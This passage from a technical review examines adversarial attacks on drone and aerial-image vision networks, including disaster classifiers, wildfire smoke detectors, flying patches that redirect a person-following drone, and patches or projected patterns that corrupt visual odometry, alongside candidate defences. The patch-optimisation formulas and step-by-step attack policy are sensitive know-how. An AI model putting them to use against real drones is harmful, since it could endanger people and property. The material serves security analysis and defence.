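Overall accuracy fell by only 2.25 points, but missed disasters rose from under 1% to about 3% of the 300 disaster images. With numbers this small, part of the rise may be chance. If the rise is real, the retrained network is worse at detecting disasters, its most important task, when it is not under attack, and attacks are presumably rare.

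Kose and Zhou say in their introduction that they compare clean and attacked accuracy across classes, but they report class-by-class figures only for clean images. At 75% accuracy, the network mislabels 100 of the 400 attacked images. The attack could hide anywhere from none of the disasters, if all 100 errors are normal scenes labelled as disasters, to a third of them, if all 100 are disasters labelled as normal.

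The attack is also untargeted, so the image ends up in whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. To hide a flood, an attacker would instead use PGD to reduce the loss for the label "normal". The share of disaster images misclassified as "normal" under this targeted attack would be a more useful measure than overall accuracy.

*Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (2025) adds a loss that balances robustness across object classes, and reports substantial improvements under PGD attacks with high accuracy on clean data. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reviews other methods that give more weight to images near the boundary between two classes. A disaster classifier could similarly give more weight to images of floods and fires that it nearly classifies as normal.

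### How strong was the attack?

With four equally common classes, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. An attack that uses the correct label to push the network towards wrong answers should bring accuracy far below that, but the undefended network's accuracy under attack stayed between 21% and 31.25%. Pixel changes of at most 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, brought it down to 31%, and raising the limit to 16 grey levels lowered it by only ten more points.

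Other undefended networks do much worse. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested eight image models on photographs of aircraft, and all eight scored below 1% under three of five PGD settings. The disaster network may be somewhat harder to fool, since similar types of aircraft are probably easier to confuse than a flood and a fire. But it seems more likely that PGD stalled on about a quarter of the images, which can happen when a network is so confident in the right answer that its gradients vanish, as they did in distilled classifiers. If PGD stalled on the undefended network, it may also have stalled on the retrained one, whose true accuracy under attack could then be well below 75%.

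Such figures can fall a long way, as research on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image (for example as road, car or sky), has shown. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked published networks that others had presented as robust and found that they were not. Training had mainly made the gradients less useful to an attacker, and damaging perturbations still existed.

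In a later, larger study, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity ran ten attacks on every image with a budget of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each. They compared networks trained only on perturbed images with networks trained on the half-and-half mix that Kose and Zhou used. The figures below are the shares of pixels labelled correctly by two network designs on two collections of photographs.

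| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 92–93% | 0% |
| Half clean, half perturbed | 88–93% | 0–0.5% |
| All perturbed | 79–85% | 39–70% |

The results depended heavily on the choice of attack. One of the half-and-half networks scored 49.6% on clean images, measured by how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. One attack lowered this only to 45.3%, which on its own would suggest a robust network. Another lowered it to 0.6%, and taking the worst result from the ten attacks for each image lowered it to 0.02%.

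These results don't prove that the disaster classifier is equally weak. The segmentation networks were trained against attacks of three or seven steps, while Kose and Zhou used at least ten. A network that gives one label per image may also behave differently from one that labels every pixel. And an even mix clearly helped Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, at least against FGSM. Still, the disaster classifier kept nearly all its clean accuracy, and Halmosi and colleagues found that networks which did so were usually not very robust.

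Kose and Zhou tested their retrained models only with PGD, the attack used in training. They ran no adaptive attack and left black-box attacks to future work. A stronger test would combine several kinds of attack and count an image as safe only if the model classified it correctly under every attack. Scoring even the existing 45 attacks this way might give a figure below 75%, because different settings may fool the network on different images.

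*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, 2026) describes FogFool, an attack that adds realistic patches of fog to aerial images and adjusts their shape until the classifier fails. Visible fog can brighten large areas by far more than the 16 grey levels of Kose and Zhou's largest budget. The attack had a success rate of 83.74% when transferred to models whose internals the attacker didn't know, and it remained effective after image compression and filtering. Fog is also a difficult case for a disaster classifier because it looks like smoke.

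### Wildfire smoke, noise and clouds

Ide and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Wildfire Prediction Models*, tested networks that detect wildfire smoke in images from fixed cameras on high ground. An early smoke plume fills only a small part of the image. They compared YOLOv8n, a convolutional network, which combines small local patterns, with RT-DETR-l, a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Their two tests didn't use gradients, so the method works on any detector, but it doesn't search for the worst possible change.

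The first test added random noise to the whole image:

$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,\sigma\,r$$

Here $r$ is random noise, $\sigma$ is the spread of the image's pixel values and $a$ is the noise level. At $a = 0.21$, the detection score fell by 87% for the transformer and 51% for the convolutional network. At this level the formula also darkens the image by multiplying every pixel by 0.79, so the noise may not explain the whole drop. Ide and Yang found the change barely visible except as a dimming. Other studies had found transformers more robust to such noise, and Ide and Yang suggest that this one did worse because it had too little training data.

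In the second test, they pasted a small picture of a cloud into each of 625 positions in 1,661 images, for just over a million trials. They write that the cloud turned about half of YOLOv8n's smoke detections and a third of RT-DETR-l's into misses, but their equations assign these figures to the opposite change, from missed smoke to detected smoke. That can't be right for YOLOv8n, because it had missed the smoke in only 165 images, so the average over all images could not exceed 10%. It is therefore unclear how often the cloud makes either model miss smoke.

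A third, clearer measure is how often each detector drew a box around the pasted cloud itself. YOLOv8n did so 32 times in the million trials, and RT-DETR-l did so 98 times. The detectors very rarely mistook the cloud for smoke, although the abstract says both generally struggled to tell them apart. Most of these mistakes happened in the middle strip of the image, where smoke usually appears. All the test images contained smoke, so the experiment can't show how often a cloud would cause a false alarm on a day without a fire.

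Ide and Yang propose adding noisy images, pasted clouds, collages and enlarged crops to the training data. Kose and Zhou cite these additions as having improved accuracy, but Ide and Yang left detailed analysis of them to later work. Training on random noise may prepare a detector for a bad camera link, but it did little to protect Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier from adversarial attacks.

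### Six networks instead of one

Another defence combines networks that make different mistakes. Lu, Sun and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement of UAV-Oriented Automatic Image Recognition*, found that perturbations computed against convolutional networks often fail against transformers, and vice versa, so they averaged the output probabilities of three networks of each kind. None of the six needed adversarial training, so the method is convenient for an operator who already has several ordinary networks.

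Suppose an attack on the convolutional networks lowers their probability for "flood" to 10%, while the transformers still give 95%. The average is 52.5%, so the image keeps its correct label. If the transformers gave only 85%, the average would be 47.5%, and the image could get another label even though half the networks classified it correctly.

Lu and colleagues tested the ensemble against six kinds of attack on two collections of aerial scenes and two of radar images. They counted every wrongly labelled image as a success for the attack. The success rate stayed below 30% in 15 of 24 cases when the attacks were computed against one of the convolutional networks, and in 14 of 24 when they were computed against one of the transformers. The lowest success rate was 9.52%, for FGSM on aerial scenes. In one case with radar images, the ensemble did worse than the undefended transformer.

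In every case the attacker targeted only one of the ensemble's six networks. An attacker who knows all six can compute the gradient of their average and run PGD on it, just as on a single network. A perturbation that fools both kinds of network may need to be larger, but the experiments don't measure by how much.

The team also built a detector that checks the networks' internal activations for signs of an attack. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that an attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so guessing gives 50%. On the aerial scenes, the detector reached 94% to 96% against FGSM and BIM. A careful attacker would instead choose one of the two other attacks tested, which search for the smallest change needed to cause a misclassification, and against those the detector reached only 81% to 85%.

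By Lu and colleagues' figures, the ensemble's six networks also need about 2 gigabytes of memory in total and 25 times as much computation per image as a single ResNet-50. They acknowledge that some of the networks are too large for a drone and suggest lighter ones. Adversarial training adds no memory or computation when the network runs. The ensemble's extra computation is much less of a problem for images that go to a ground station before anyone acts on them.

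## Printed patches that redirect a person-following drone

A person-following network, unlike a disaster classifier, steers its drone, so an attacker who controls its output can influence where the drone flies. Hanfeld and colleagues developed such an attack in two papers from 2023. The first, presented at a workshop, computes a single adversarial patch and tests it on stored images. The second, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, adds more patches, a method for moving them and test flights. In both papers the attacker's drone carries the patch, so the attacker can place it anywhere in the victim's view and keep it there as the victim moves.

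### How the victim follows a person

The attacked drone is a Crazyflie, a 27-gram research drone about 10 centimetres across. It runs PULP-Frontnet, a neural network introduced in *Fully Onboard AI-powered Human-Drone Pose Estimation* (Palossi, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2021). The network takes a greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels and outputs four numbers: the person's distance ahead ($x$), to the side ($y$) and up or down ($z$), and the angle at which the person's head is turned. It has no output for "nobody in view", so it gives the drone a position whatever the camera shows.

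On test images of people it had not seen in training, the largest version of the network was off by about 0.2 metres in $x$ and in $y$, and by 28 degrees in the head angle. A Kalman filter, which combines each new estimate with a prediction from earlier ones, smooths the outputs and estimates how fast the person is walking. The controller then computes a velocity:

$$v = \frac{p_H + \Delta\, e_H - p_D}{\tau} + v_H$$

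Here $p_H$ is the person's estimated position, $e_H$ the direction the person faces, $p_D$ the drone's position and $v_H$ the person's estimated velocity. The drone tries to reach a point at distance $\Delta$ in front of the person's face in time $\tau$. The software caps the speed at 1 metre per second.

Palossi and colleagues flew the drone 18 times indoors with $\Delta$ set to 1.3 metres, and it completed every run. Its median position error was 41 centimetres, compared with 26 centimetres when a motion-capture system supplied the person's exact position.

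### Aiming the network at a chosen position

The attacker picks $K$ false positions for the person, written $\bar{p}_1$ to $\bar{p}_K$, and looks for one patch $P$ that can produce all of them, depending on where it appears in the image. The loss to minimise is

$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{C \in S}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\bar{p}_k - f(\mathrm{place}(C, P, T_k))\right\|_2$$

$S$ is a collection of camera images, $f$ is the network, and $T_k$ holds the size and position at which the patch must appear to produce target $k$. The function "place" pastes the patch into image $C$. The formula doesn't use the person's true position, so the attacker needs no labelled data. A low loss means that the network outputs the chosen position wherever the person is in the image.

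Because the pasting step is differentiable, the gradient gives the effect of making a pixel of the patch brighter, moving the patch slightly to the left, or making it a little larger. With a flying patch, the attacker can move the patch across the victim's image by flying sideways and enlarge it by flying closer. Hanfeld and colleagues left out rotation because an ordinary quadrotor can't hold a chosen tilt while it hovers.

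Both drones wobble in flight, so the program applies the random shifts, rescaling and noise that are usual for printed patterns. The later paper also distorts the patch's perspective in nine out of ten cases, to imitate how airflow bends and turns the sheet. The patch has to keep the loss low on average across these variations, so the search tends to find patterns that don't depend on exact alignment.

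On stored images, the reported losses are mostly around 0.05, which by the formula is a distance of 5 centimetres from the attacker's target position. PULP-Frontnet's root-mean-square error in locating a real person is about 40 centimetres. The patched network's output is therefore closer to the attacker's target than the unattacked network's output is to a real person's position, presumably because people vary in height, clothing and posture, while the patch is always the same.

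The workshop paper used 4,028 stored images that Palossi and colleagues had recorded in a single room, nine tenths of them to compute the patch and the rest to test it. This made the test easy in one respect, because the test images show the same room, and probably the same people, as the images used to compute the patch.

### Which starting picture works best

Hanfeld and colleagues expected a patch that starts as a picture of a person to work better than one that starts blank. They ran ten trials for each starting picture and reported the best optimisation method in each case.

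| Starting picture | Mean test loss | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Face 2 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Face 3 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| White | 0.099 | 0.065 |
| Random noise | 0.053 | 0.040 |

Only the first face is clearly better than random noise. The finished patches no longer look like people, but the unaltered face already shifted the network's output when the team pasted it in at a suitable position, as expected for a network trained to find people. Some of the effect may therefore not need an adversarial pattern. A printed photograph of a person might also redirect the drone, though probably less precisely.

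### Several patches and their positions

One patch can produce only a limited number of different outputs. In the workshop paper, the attack worked best with up to four targets. Targets at heights more than half a metre above or below the camera were difficult because few of the network's training images contain such heights. Targets on one side were also harder because the people in the attacker's images mostly stood on the other. An attacker could probably remove this second weakness by mirroring the images.

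The later paper therefore divides the targets among $M$ patches. For each target, it weights the patches by a function called softmin, which gives more weight to a patch with a lower loss:

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-L_m}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

Suppose two patches have losses of 0.2 and 1.2 for the same target. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the weighted loss is 0.47. Because the weights also shift as the losses change, a small improvement to the better patch lowers the weighted loss about 13 times as much as the same improvement to the worse one. The optimisation therefore improves the better patch for this target, and the other can specialise in a different target. The effect fades as both patches improve. At losses of 0.05 and 0.25, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.45.

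In tests with up to ten targets and five trials, three patches gave a much lower loss per target than one patch, and five were only slightly better than three. A single drone can carry four patches on the sides of a box, so one attacking drone is enough in most cases.

Both papers compare four ways to optimise a patch and its positions. "Fixed" optimisation, which the team took from an earlier attack on person detectors, sets the positions at random and changes only the patch. "Joint" optimisation updates the patch and positions together by gradient descent, but it can get stuck because small moves from a poor position may not improve the attack. "Split" optimisation therefore alternates between improving the patch and searching for better positions. For each position, it tries 20 starting points, 19 of them random, and keeps the best. "Hybrid" optimisation runs the joint method first, then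 searches the positions as split optimisation does.

| | One patch, original network | Two patches, original network | One patch, quantised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid loss compared with joint | 42% lower | 14% lower | 11% higher |
| Hybrid loss compared with split | 4% lower | 0.5% lower | 6% higher |
| Computing time of split and hybrid compared with joint | about 30 times | about 10 times | not reported |

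The hybrid method performs best in the first two columns, but its lead over the joint method shrinks and then disappears. Since the random restarts also multiply the computing time, both papers suggest joint optimisation as the practical choice. Hanfeld and colleagues noticed that the restarts found better positions only in the first few rounds, so an attacker could run them only at the start and get most of the benefit with much less computation.

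The last column concerns the network that actually flies. The Crazyflie's processor works with 8-bit integers, so Palossi and colleagues quantised the network, which means rounding its weights and internal values to a small set of levels. That changes the network slightly, and a patch computed for the original might no longer fit. The team tested both kinds of patch on the quantised network:

| Method | Loss of a patch computed on the original network | Loss of a patch computed on the quantised network |
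|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.401 | 0.162 |
| Joint | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| Split | 0.192 | 0.048 |
| Hybrid | 0.053 | 0.051 |

Quantisation offers no protection, since an attacker who has only the original weights still gets a loss of 0.052 with the joint method. The later paper describes the joint patch computed on the quantised network as 12% more effective, but the difference of 0.006 is small next to that patch's reported standard deviation of 0.024. With the split method, computing the patch on the quantised network instead of the original cuts the loss by three quarters.

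### From a false position to a flight path

A false position is useful to an attacker only if it moves the victim somewhere in particular. The attack policy works backwards from the place where the attacker wants the victim to be:

1. For every target, compute where the victim's controller would send the drone if the network output exactly that position.
2. Choose the target whose destination is closest to the desired one.
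3. Look up the patch for this target, and the place and size at which it must appear in the victim's image. Convert these into a position in front of the victim, using the known properties of its camera.
4. Fly the attacking drone there and turn it so that the right patch faces the victim. Repeat as both drones move.

With the original controller, the drone hovers when a person stands 1.3 metres in front of it and faces it. Suppose a patch then makes the network output a distance of 2 metres, one of the ten targets in the papers. The controller responds to the 0.7 metre difference by moving the drone forward, and if $\tau$ is one second, the command is 0.7 metres per second. If the attacker keeps the patch at the same place in the drone's view, the output stays at 2 metres as the drone advances, so the Kalman filter estimates that the person is walking away at the drone's speed. The controller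 adds that speed to the command, which soon reaches the cap of 1 metre per second. The drone would reach the real person in about two seconds.

This example assumes that the network still gives the correct head angle. The attack's targets fix only $x$, $y$ and $z$, but the original controller places its goal in front of the face. A 28-degree error, which is ordinary for this network, moves that goal by about 0.6 metres. To steer the original system precisely, an attacker would have to control the angle too. How much this matters is unclear from the test flights, because the original flight software was not public, so the team wrote its own version.

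The policy also requires the victim's position and orientation. Motion-capture cameras can measure these in a laboratory, but outdoors the attacking drone would have to estimate them with its own sensors while carrying the paper patch in wind.

### What happened in flight

Neither paper includes a closed-loop simulation, so the evidence comes only from stored images and real flights. For the flights, the team computed two patches for five targets, using the earlier images and 2,116 more from its own laboratory. One attacking drone carried a sheet with a patch on each side. The goal was to make the victim drone fly a smooth curve that swung up to half a metre to either side, at a constant distance and height. The later paper describes three experiments but doesn't report how often the team repeated any of them.

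| In the room with the victim | Mean distance from the attacker's curve | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| The attacking drone | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| A person and the attacking drone | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

The best-looking result for the attack, in the last row, is partly due to chance. Halfway through that experiment, the person drew the victim drone away from the patch, but the error stayed low because the person happened to walk near the attacker's curve. The experiment shows that a patch can make the drone stop following a visible person for a while, but that the person can get it to follow them again.

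Without a person in the room, the victim was on average 0.47 metres from the curve, only 0.10 metres closer than when it followed a person and was not attacked. A drone that hovered at the middle of the curve would never be more than 0.5 metres away. If the curve was a sine wave, the hovering drone's average distance would be about 0.32 metres, less than the victim's in either experiment with the attacking drone. The averages therefore can't show that the victim followed the curve. The team's video and its account of the flights are better evidence that the victim followed the attacker.

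Errors of this size are normal for this drone even when nobody attacks it. Cereda, Giusti and Palossi (2026), in *NanoCockpit*, used the same network to keep a drone 1.5 metres in front of a walking person and measured mean position errors of 0.80 to 1.01 metres, with three runs at each of three frame rates. They used a different path and error measure, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a drone that follows people with errors this large won't follow a patch to the centimetre either. The attacking drone also had to fly slowly because the sheet caused so much drag.

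The flights lack a control with a blank sheet or an ordinary photograph of a face. PULP-Frontnet always outputs a position, so in a room without people it may well respond to whatever stands out, including a small drone with a white sheet. Flying the same route several times each with a blank sheet, a photograph and the computed patch would show how much of the effect comes from the adversarial pattern.

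### Why control over the direction matters

Tian and colleagues' attacks on DroNet could force a large error but could not control whether it was to the left or right. Errors partly cancel out when the attacker cannot choose their direction. A drone pushed at 0.5 metres per second is typically about 4 metres from its starting point after a minute if the direction changes at random every second, but 30 metres away if the direction stays the same. That may be far enough to put it beyond a wall, over a road or where a thief can take it.

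An attacker can also correct a targeted attack while it is under way, by changing the patch or its position when the drone drifts off the intended path. An untargeted attack does not allow this control. The drone might brake, turn toward open space or hit something at once. An operator is likely to take over a drone that behaves erratically, but one that follows an imaginary person at walking pace appears to be working.

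An arbitrary error can still be more harmful than a targeted one in a narrow space, where any sudden movement ends in a collision. Neither does much damage on this drone, a Crazyflie that weighs about 35 grams with its camera and sensor boards. At 1 metre per second, it carries less than 0.02 joules of energy. A 1-kilogram drone at 10 metres per second carries 50 joules, nearly 3,000 times as much. For safety, it matters far more whether the attack works on larger drones than how accurate it is on a Crazyflie.

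### What limits the attack

The attacker needs the network's weights. PULP-Frontnet's are public, but a manufacturer's may not be, and neither paper tests a patch on a network that the attacker doesn't know. Transferring a patch from the original network to its quantised version is much easier, since the two are nearly the same.

The patch is also easy to see. Anyone being followed by a drone would notice a second one carrying a printed sheet in front of the first, so the attack suits places where nobody is watching or where the targeted drone's owner can't react in time.

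It is unclear whether the camera's low resolution helps the attacker or the defender. An image of 160 by 96 pixels can hold only coarse patterns, which are easy to print and survive blur. A sharper camera would give the attacker more pixels but would also show the network more detail of the real person. Both papers study one network, the flights took place indoors, and the team had computed the patches using images from its own laboratory. It is still unknown how well the attack would work in an unfamiliar building, in sunlight or in wind.

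*Adversarial Attacks On Aerial Vehicle Policies*, an earlier poster by Hanfeld, Hönig and colleagues, listed several patches, real flights and the quantised network as future work. The second 2023 paper covers all three and proposes teams of attacking drones as the next step, but the group doesn't seem to have published a further attack since. *FlyTrap* (2025), by other researchers, applies physical attacks to commercial drones that track a target.

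### Defences that nobody has tried on this task

Neither 2023 paper tests a defence, and no one seems to have published one for person-following networks like these. Adversarial training would require computing new patches against the current network throughout training, because a network trained to resist one pattern may still be vulnerable to another. PULP-Frontnet's roughly 300,000 weights may be too few for this to work, since Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need extra capacity.

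Existing patch defences mostly protect networks that detect or classify objects. In *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024) treat a patch as something that covers part of an object and try to remove it from the image. Their method doesn't need training on adversarial patches, but they designed it for patches that lie on the object, whereas a flying patch can hover beside the person. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025) is closer to the person-following task. Its detector, Ad_YOLO+, lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on a tracking system in AirSim, a flight simulator. But a detector can indicate that an image contains no person, which lets the drone hover, and PULP-Frontnet can't do this.

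Computing power further limits the choice of defenses. *PatchBlock* (2026) cleans images before they reach the network and is meant for small devices, but its tests included Nvidia's Jetson Orin boards, which are far more powerful than a Crazyflie's processor.

*CertVLA* (2026) gives guarantees for continuous robot control, where the network outputs a movement rather than a label. The guarantees relate the robot's actions to what its network would output with the attack erased from the image, if the attack covers a limited area. Defences of this kind run the network on several copies of each image, with different parts masked. Cereda and colleagues ran PULP-Frontnet up to 48 times a second on the drone. If the drone processed only 12 camera frames a second, it could run the network on four masked copies of each. In their tests, the slower rate raised the mean following error from 0.80 to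 0.96 metres. Four masks that together cover the picture would each have to hide at least a quarter of it, and would often hide the person as well.

The drone could check the person's apparent speed with very little computation and reject implausible outputs, much as PX4 rejects implausible GPS readings. For example, if a person stands 1.3 metres ahead and a patch suddenly moves the output to 1 metre ahead and 1 metre to the side, the person appears to move more than a metre between two frames. At 48 frames a second, that is about 50 metres per second. An attacker could get around the check by starting with a false position close to the real one and shifting it gradually, but this needs many closely spaced targets, and the attack becomes less accurate as their number grows.

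## Patches that corrupt a drone's estimate of its own motion

Visual odometry estimates how the camera has moved since the previous image and adds up these movements to give the drone's position. An error caused by a patch therefore stays in the position estimate after the drone has flown past. A person-following network estimates the person's position afresh from each image, so its error disappears soon after the patch leaves the view. Drones depend on visual odometry most where satellite positioning is poor, such as indoors or between tall buildings.

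### From two images to a position

Monocular visual odometry uses a single camera. Wang, Hu and Scherer (2020), in *TartanVO*, built a network that works in two stages. The first compares two successive images and estimates the optical flow, which is how far each point has shifted across the picture. The second turns the flow into a movement $q_t$ and a rotation $R_t$. Chaining the results gives the drone's position $p$ and orientation $Q$:

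$$p_{t+1} = p_t + Q_t\,q_t, \qquad Q_{t+1} = Q_t R_t$$

An error in one estimated movement shifts all later positions by the same amount. An error in rotation does more damage because it changes $Q$, which turns every later movement in the wrong direction.

One camera can't measure distance, because flying 1 metre past a wall looks the same as flying 2 metres past a wall that is twice as large and twice as far away. TartanVO therefore estimates only the direction of each movement, and the length has to come from another source, such as a speed sensor.

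### How small errors add up

Suppose a drone flies straight ahead and its camera takes a picture every 10 centimetres. The table shows how far the position estimate drifts to one side when every step has a small error. For the random errors, it gives the typical (root-mean-square) drift.

| Error in each step | After 10 m | After 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm, always to the same side | 10 cm | 1 m |
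| 1 mm, to the left or right at random | 1 cm | 3 cm |
| 0.01° of rotation, always the same way | 9 cm | 8.7 m |
| 0.01° of rotation, either way at random | 1 cm | 32 cm |

Over 100 metres, errors of constant sign cause about 30 times as much position error as random errors of the same size. The position error caused by rotation grows especially fast because the heading gets worse as the drone moves. Knuth and Barooah (2013) proved in *Error growth in position estimation from noisy relative pose measurements* that this rapid growth can't last, and that in the long run the average error and the variance both grow at most in proportion to time. In the example, a constant rotation error would eventually bend the estimated path into a circle with a circumference of 3.6 kilometres.

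Even without an attack, visual odometry makes errors that always have the same sign, and an attacker needs to make this bias larger. *Bias Compensation in Visual Odometry* (2012) reports the bias from more than 25 kilometres of driving with a stereo camera, and correcting for it typically removed about half of the error.

### A loss over the whole flight

Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, computed a patch that does this to TartanVO. Their attack is white-box, and it maximises the position error summed over the flight:

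$$\ell(P) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left\|\hat{p}_l(P) - p_l\right\|_2$$

Here $p_l$ is the true position after $l$ steps, and $\hat{p}_l(P)$ is the estimate when patch $P$ is in view. Summing the accumulated errors rewards a patch whose errors point the same way. A loss that measured each step separately would also reward a patch that pushed the estimate left in one step and right in the next, even though the final estimate would hardly change. The summed loss doesn't specify a direction, so the attack is untargeted.

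A second version of the loss also counts stretches that begin partway through the flight. Patches trained with it worked best on unseen paths, as the team had expected.

The patch stays on one wall, so its shape in the image changes as the drone moves. Because it is flat, a homography gives the exact position of each of its points $(u, v)$ in the image:

$$(u,v) \;\mapsto\; \left(\frac{h_1u+h_2v+h_3}{h_7u+h_8v+h_9},\; \frac{h_4u+h_5v+h_6}{h_7u+h_8v+h_9}\right)$$

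The division makes the far side of a square look shorter than the near side. The numbers $h_1$ to $h_9$ depend on the lens and the camera's position relative to the wall, so the program recomputes them for every frame.

The pasted patch also needs realistic brightness. For each frame, the team used one image $I^0$ in which the patch area is black and another, $I^1$, in which it is white, and blended them according to the patch's colours:

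$$I^P = I^0 + H(P) \odot (I^1 - I^0)$$

$H(P)$ is the patch after the homography. If black appears as 0.1 and white as 0.8 in the scene's lighting, a mid-grey patch pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.45. The two images are identical outside the patch. The team optimised the patch with PGD.

The finished patch is a stationary part of the scene, so it moves across the image exactly as the wall does. A system that measured optical flow perfectly would make no extra error, so the attack relies on mistakes in the network's estimates.

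### The error on unseen paths

The simulated drone flew through a city at 5 metres per second towards a 30-metre square patch on the side of a building. The patch filled 22% of the image on average, and each of the 100 paths was about 10 metres long. For the real data, the team flew a DJI Tello, a small consumer drone, along 48 paths of about 1.56 metres in an indoor arena with motion-capture cameras. They used printed markers to find the patch area in each recorded frame and estimate its black and white levels, as they explain in the supplement to their paper. They then inserted the patch digitally, so the real drone never flew in front of a printed copy.

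The first two rows of the table cover paths whose starting points the team did not use to compute the patch. The errors without the optimised patch are calculated from the published ratios.

| Test | Error without the optimised patch | Error with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, after 10 m | 2.6 m | 6.1 m | 2.37 |
| Real recordings, after 1.56 m | 0.23 m | 0.30 m | 1.28 |
| Closed-loop simulation, after 45 m | 28.5 m | 32 m | 1.12 |

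The team gave TartanVO the true length of every movement, so the patch could corrupt only its estimates of direction and rotation. If the estimated path in the first row were straight but pointed the wrong way, it would be off by about 35 degrees with the patch and 15 degrees without it.

The error depends heavily on patch size. In the simulation, a patch that filled 10% of the image raised the error by a factor of 1.84, while one that filled 7.5% raised it by a factor of only 1.20. The patch in the real recordings filled 8.8% and raised the error by a factor of 1.28, which is about what we would expect from its size, although the paths in those recordings were also much shorter.

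In the closed-loop test, a simple path follower steered the simulated drone using TartanVO's position estimates. Even without the attack, the estimate was off by 63% of the distance flown, which is too inaccurate for real flight. The best of four patches raised the error to 71%. This is weak evidence for Nemcovsky and colleagues' warning that a patch could push a vehicle onto a collision course. A test on a system that normally navigates well would be more informative. Nemcovsky and colleagues tried no defence, so it is unknown whether adversarial training would protect an odometry network.

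### Is it the pattern or the board?

Any large board hides windows, ledges and other details that visual odometry could use, so the comparison has to separate that harm from the harm done by the optimised pattern. For their baseline, Nemcovsky and colleagues used a black board of the same size as the patch, so the errors "without the optimised patch" already include the effect of covering the wall.

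They also tested a white board, random patterns and the optimised patch with its pixels shuffled. All gave slightly smaller errors than the black board. The shuffled patch has the same colours as the original, so the increase in error from the optimised patch must come from how its pixels are arranged.

However, shuffling also destroys every large shape and leaves fine noise that may blur towards grey at a distance. An ordinary advertisement with big letters and strong edges, or the optimised patch turned upside down, would be a more demanding comparison. Without a test on the bare wall, it is also unclear how much error the board itself adds.

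### A moving picture that needs no machine learning

Some drones use visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which builds a map while it tracks the camera and can correct drift when the drone returns to a known place. ORB-SLAM3, a widely used visual SLAM program, finds corner points with fixed rules instead of a neural network, matches them between images, and computes the camera's motion from their shifts.

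In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) distorted a drone's estimate of its own motion by projecting an irregular black-and-white pattern that moved steadily in one direction. A passenger in a stationary train can have the same illusion when the train alongside starts to move. The attacker needs no gradients or model weights, but has to know the drone's route and that the drone uses ORB-SLAM3. The attacker also chooses the direction of the error, which the loss used by Nemcovsky and colleagues doesn't allow.

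A real, stationary camera 0.8 metres from the screen appeared to move by up to 252 metres in 30 seconds. The screen has to fill much of the camera's view for the attack to work. When its share of the view dropped from 54% to 46% in simulation, the apparent shift for one pattern fell from 81 to 13 metres and tracking failed. Another pattern still caused a shift of 93 metres at 46%, so there is no sharp limit at one half. A checkerboard didn't work because the program's corner detector found no corners in it.

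In a closed-loop simulation, a drone followed a route 3 metres above a warehouse floor towards a screen 9 metres high and 12 metres wide. The pattern on the screen moved down, which raised the drone's estimate of its height, so the controller flew it lower. Ebine and colleagues report that the drone ended about 70 metres below its starting point, though they give the figure as about 60 metres in their conclusion. It had started on the ground, so the simulator must have let it pass through the floor. A real drone would have crashed after descending 3 metres. Smaller screens caused smaller deviations.

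In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori also moved a patch's content in a fixed direction in simulation and reported serious errors in feature-based visual odometry.

### Checking the camera against inertial sensors

Nearly every drone carries accelerometers and gyroscopes for stability, and visual-inertial odometry combines their readings with the camera's images. The stationary camera in the projector experiment seemed to move at an average of 8.4 metres per second, but an accelerometer would have registered no acceleration to explain that speed. Ebine and colleagues propose combining the camera with inertial sensors or LiDAR, but tested neither. A barometer or a downward-pointing distance sensor would have been enough to reveal their simulated drone's descent.

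Inertial sensors are reliable only for a short time, because their errors accumulate too. If an accelerometer is off by 0.05 metres per second squared, the position error grows to 0.1 metres after 2 seconds, 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. The simulated flights towards the 30-metre patch lasted 2 seconds, so an inertial estimate that began with the right speed and heading would have exposed an error of 6.1 metres. But TartanVO's ordinary error of 2.6 metres would also have set off a sensitive alarm. Less accurate odometry needs a less sensitive alarm to avoid false alerts, which lets an attacker cause larger errors without being detected.

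*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that detectors which compare a drone's sensors respond well to sudden jumps but can miss a slowly growing bias for a long time. Saha, Absur and Debroy (2025), in *Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Slow-Pose Drift in Offloaded Visual-Inertial Odometry*, describe the same problem in virtual-reality headsets that offload their odometry to a server. Their detector learns normal patterns of motion from sessions without attacks and looks for departures from them.

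Visual-inertial odometry also gets worse where the camera sees little texture, a common problem in inspection. In *Not Losing Your Way*, D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026) had a drone create its own landmarks by dropping markers or marking walls, which cut the position error by about 35%. These landmarks might also help against a patch by giving the software more genuine features to track, but the paper didn't test them under attack.

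### Checking against satellites and maps

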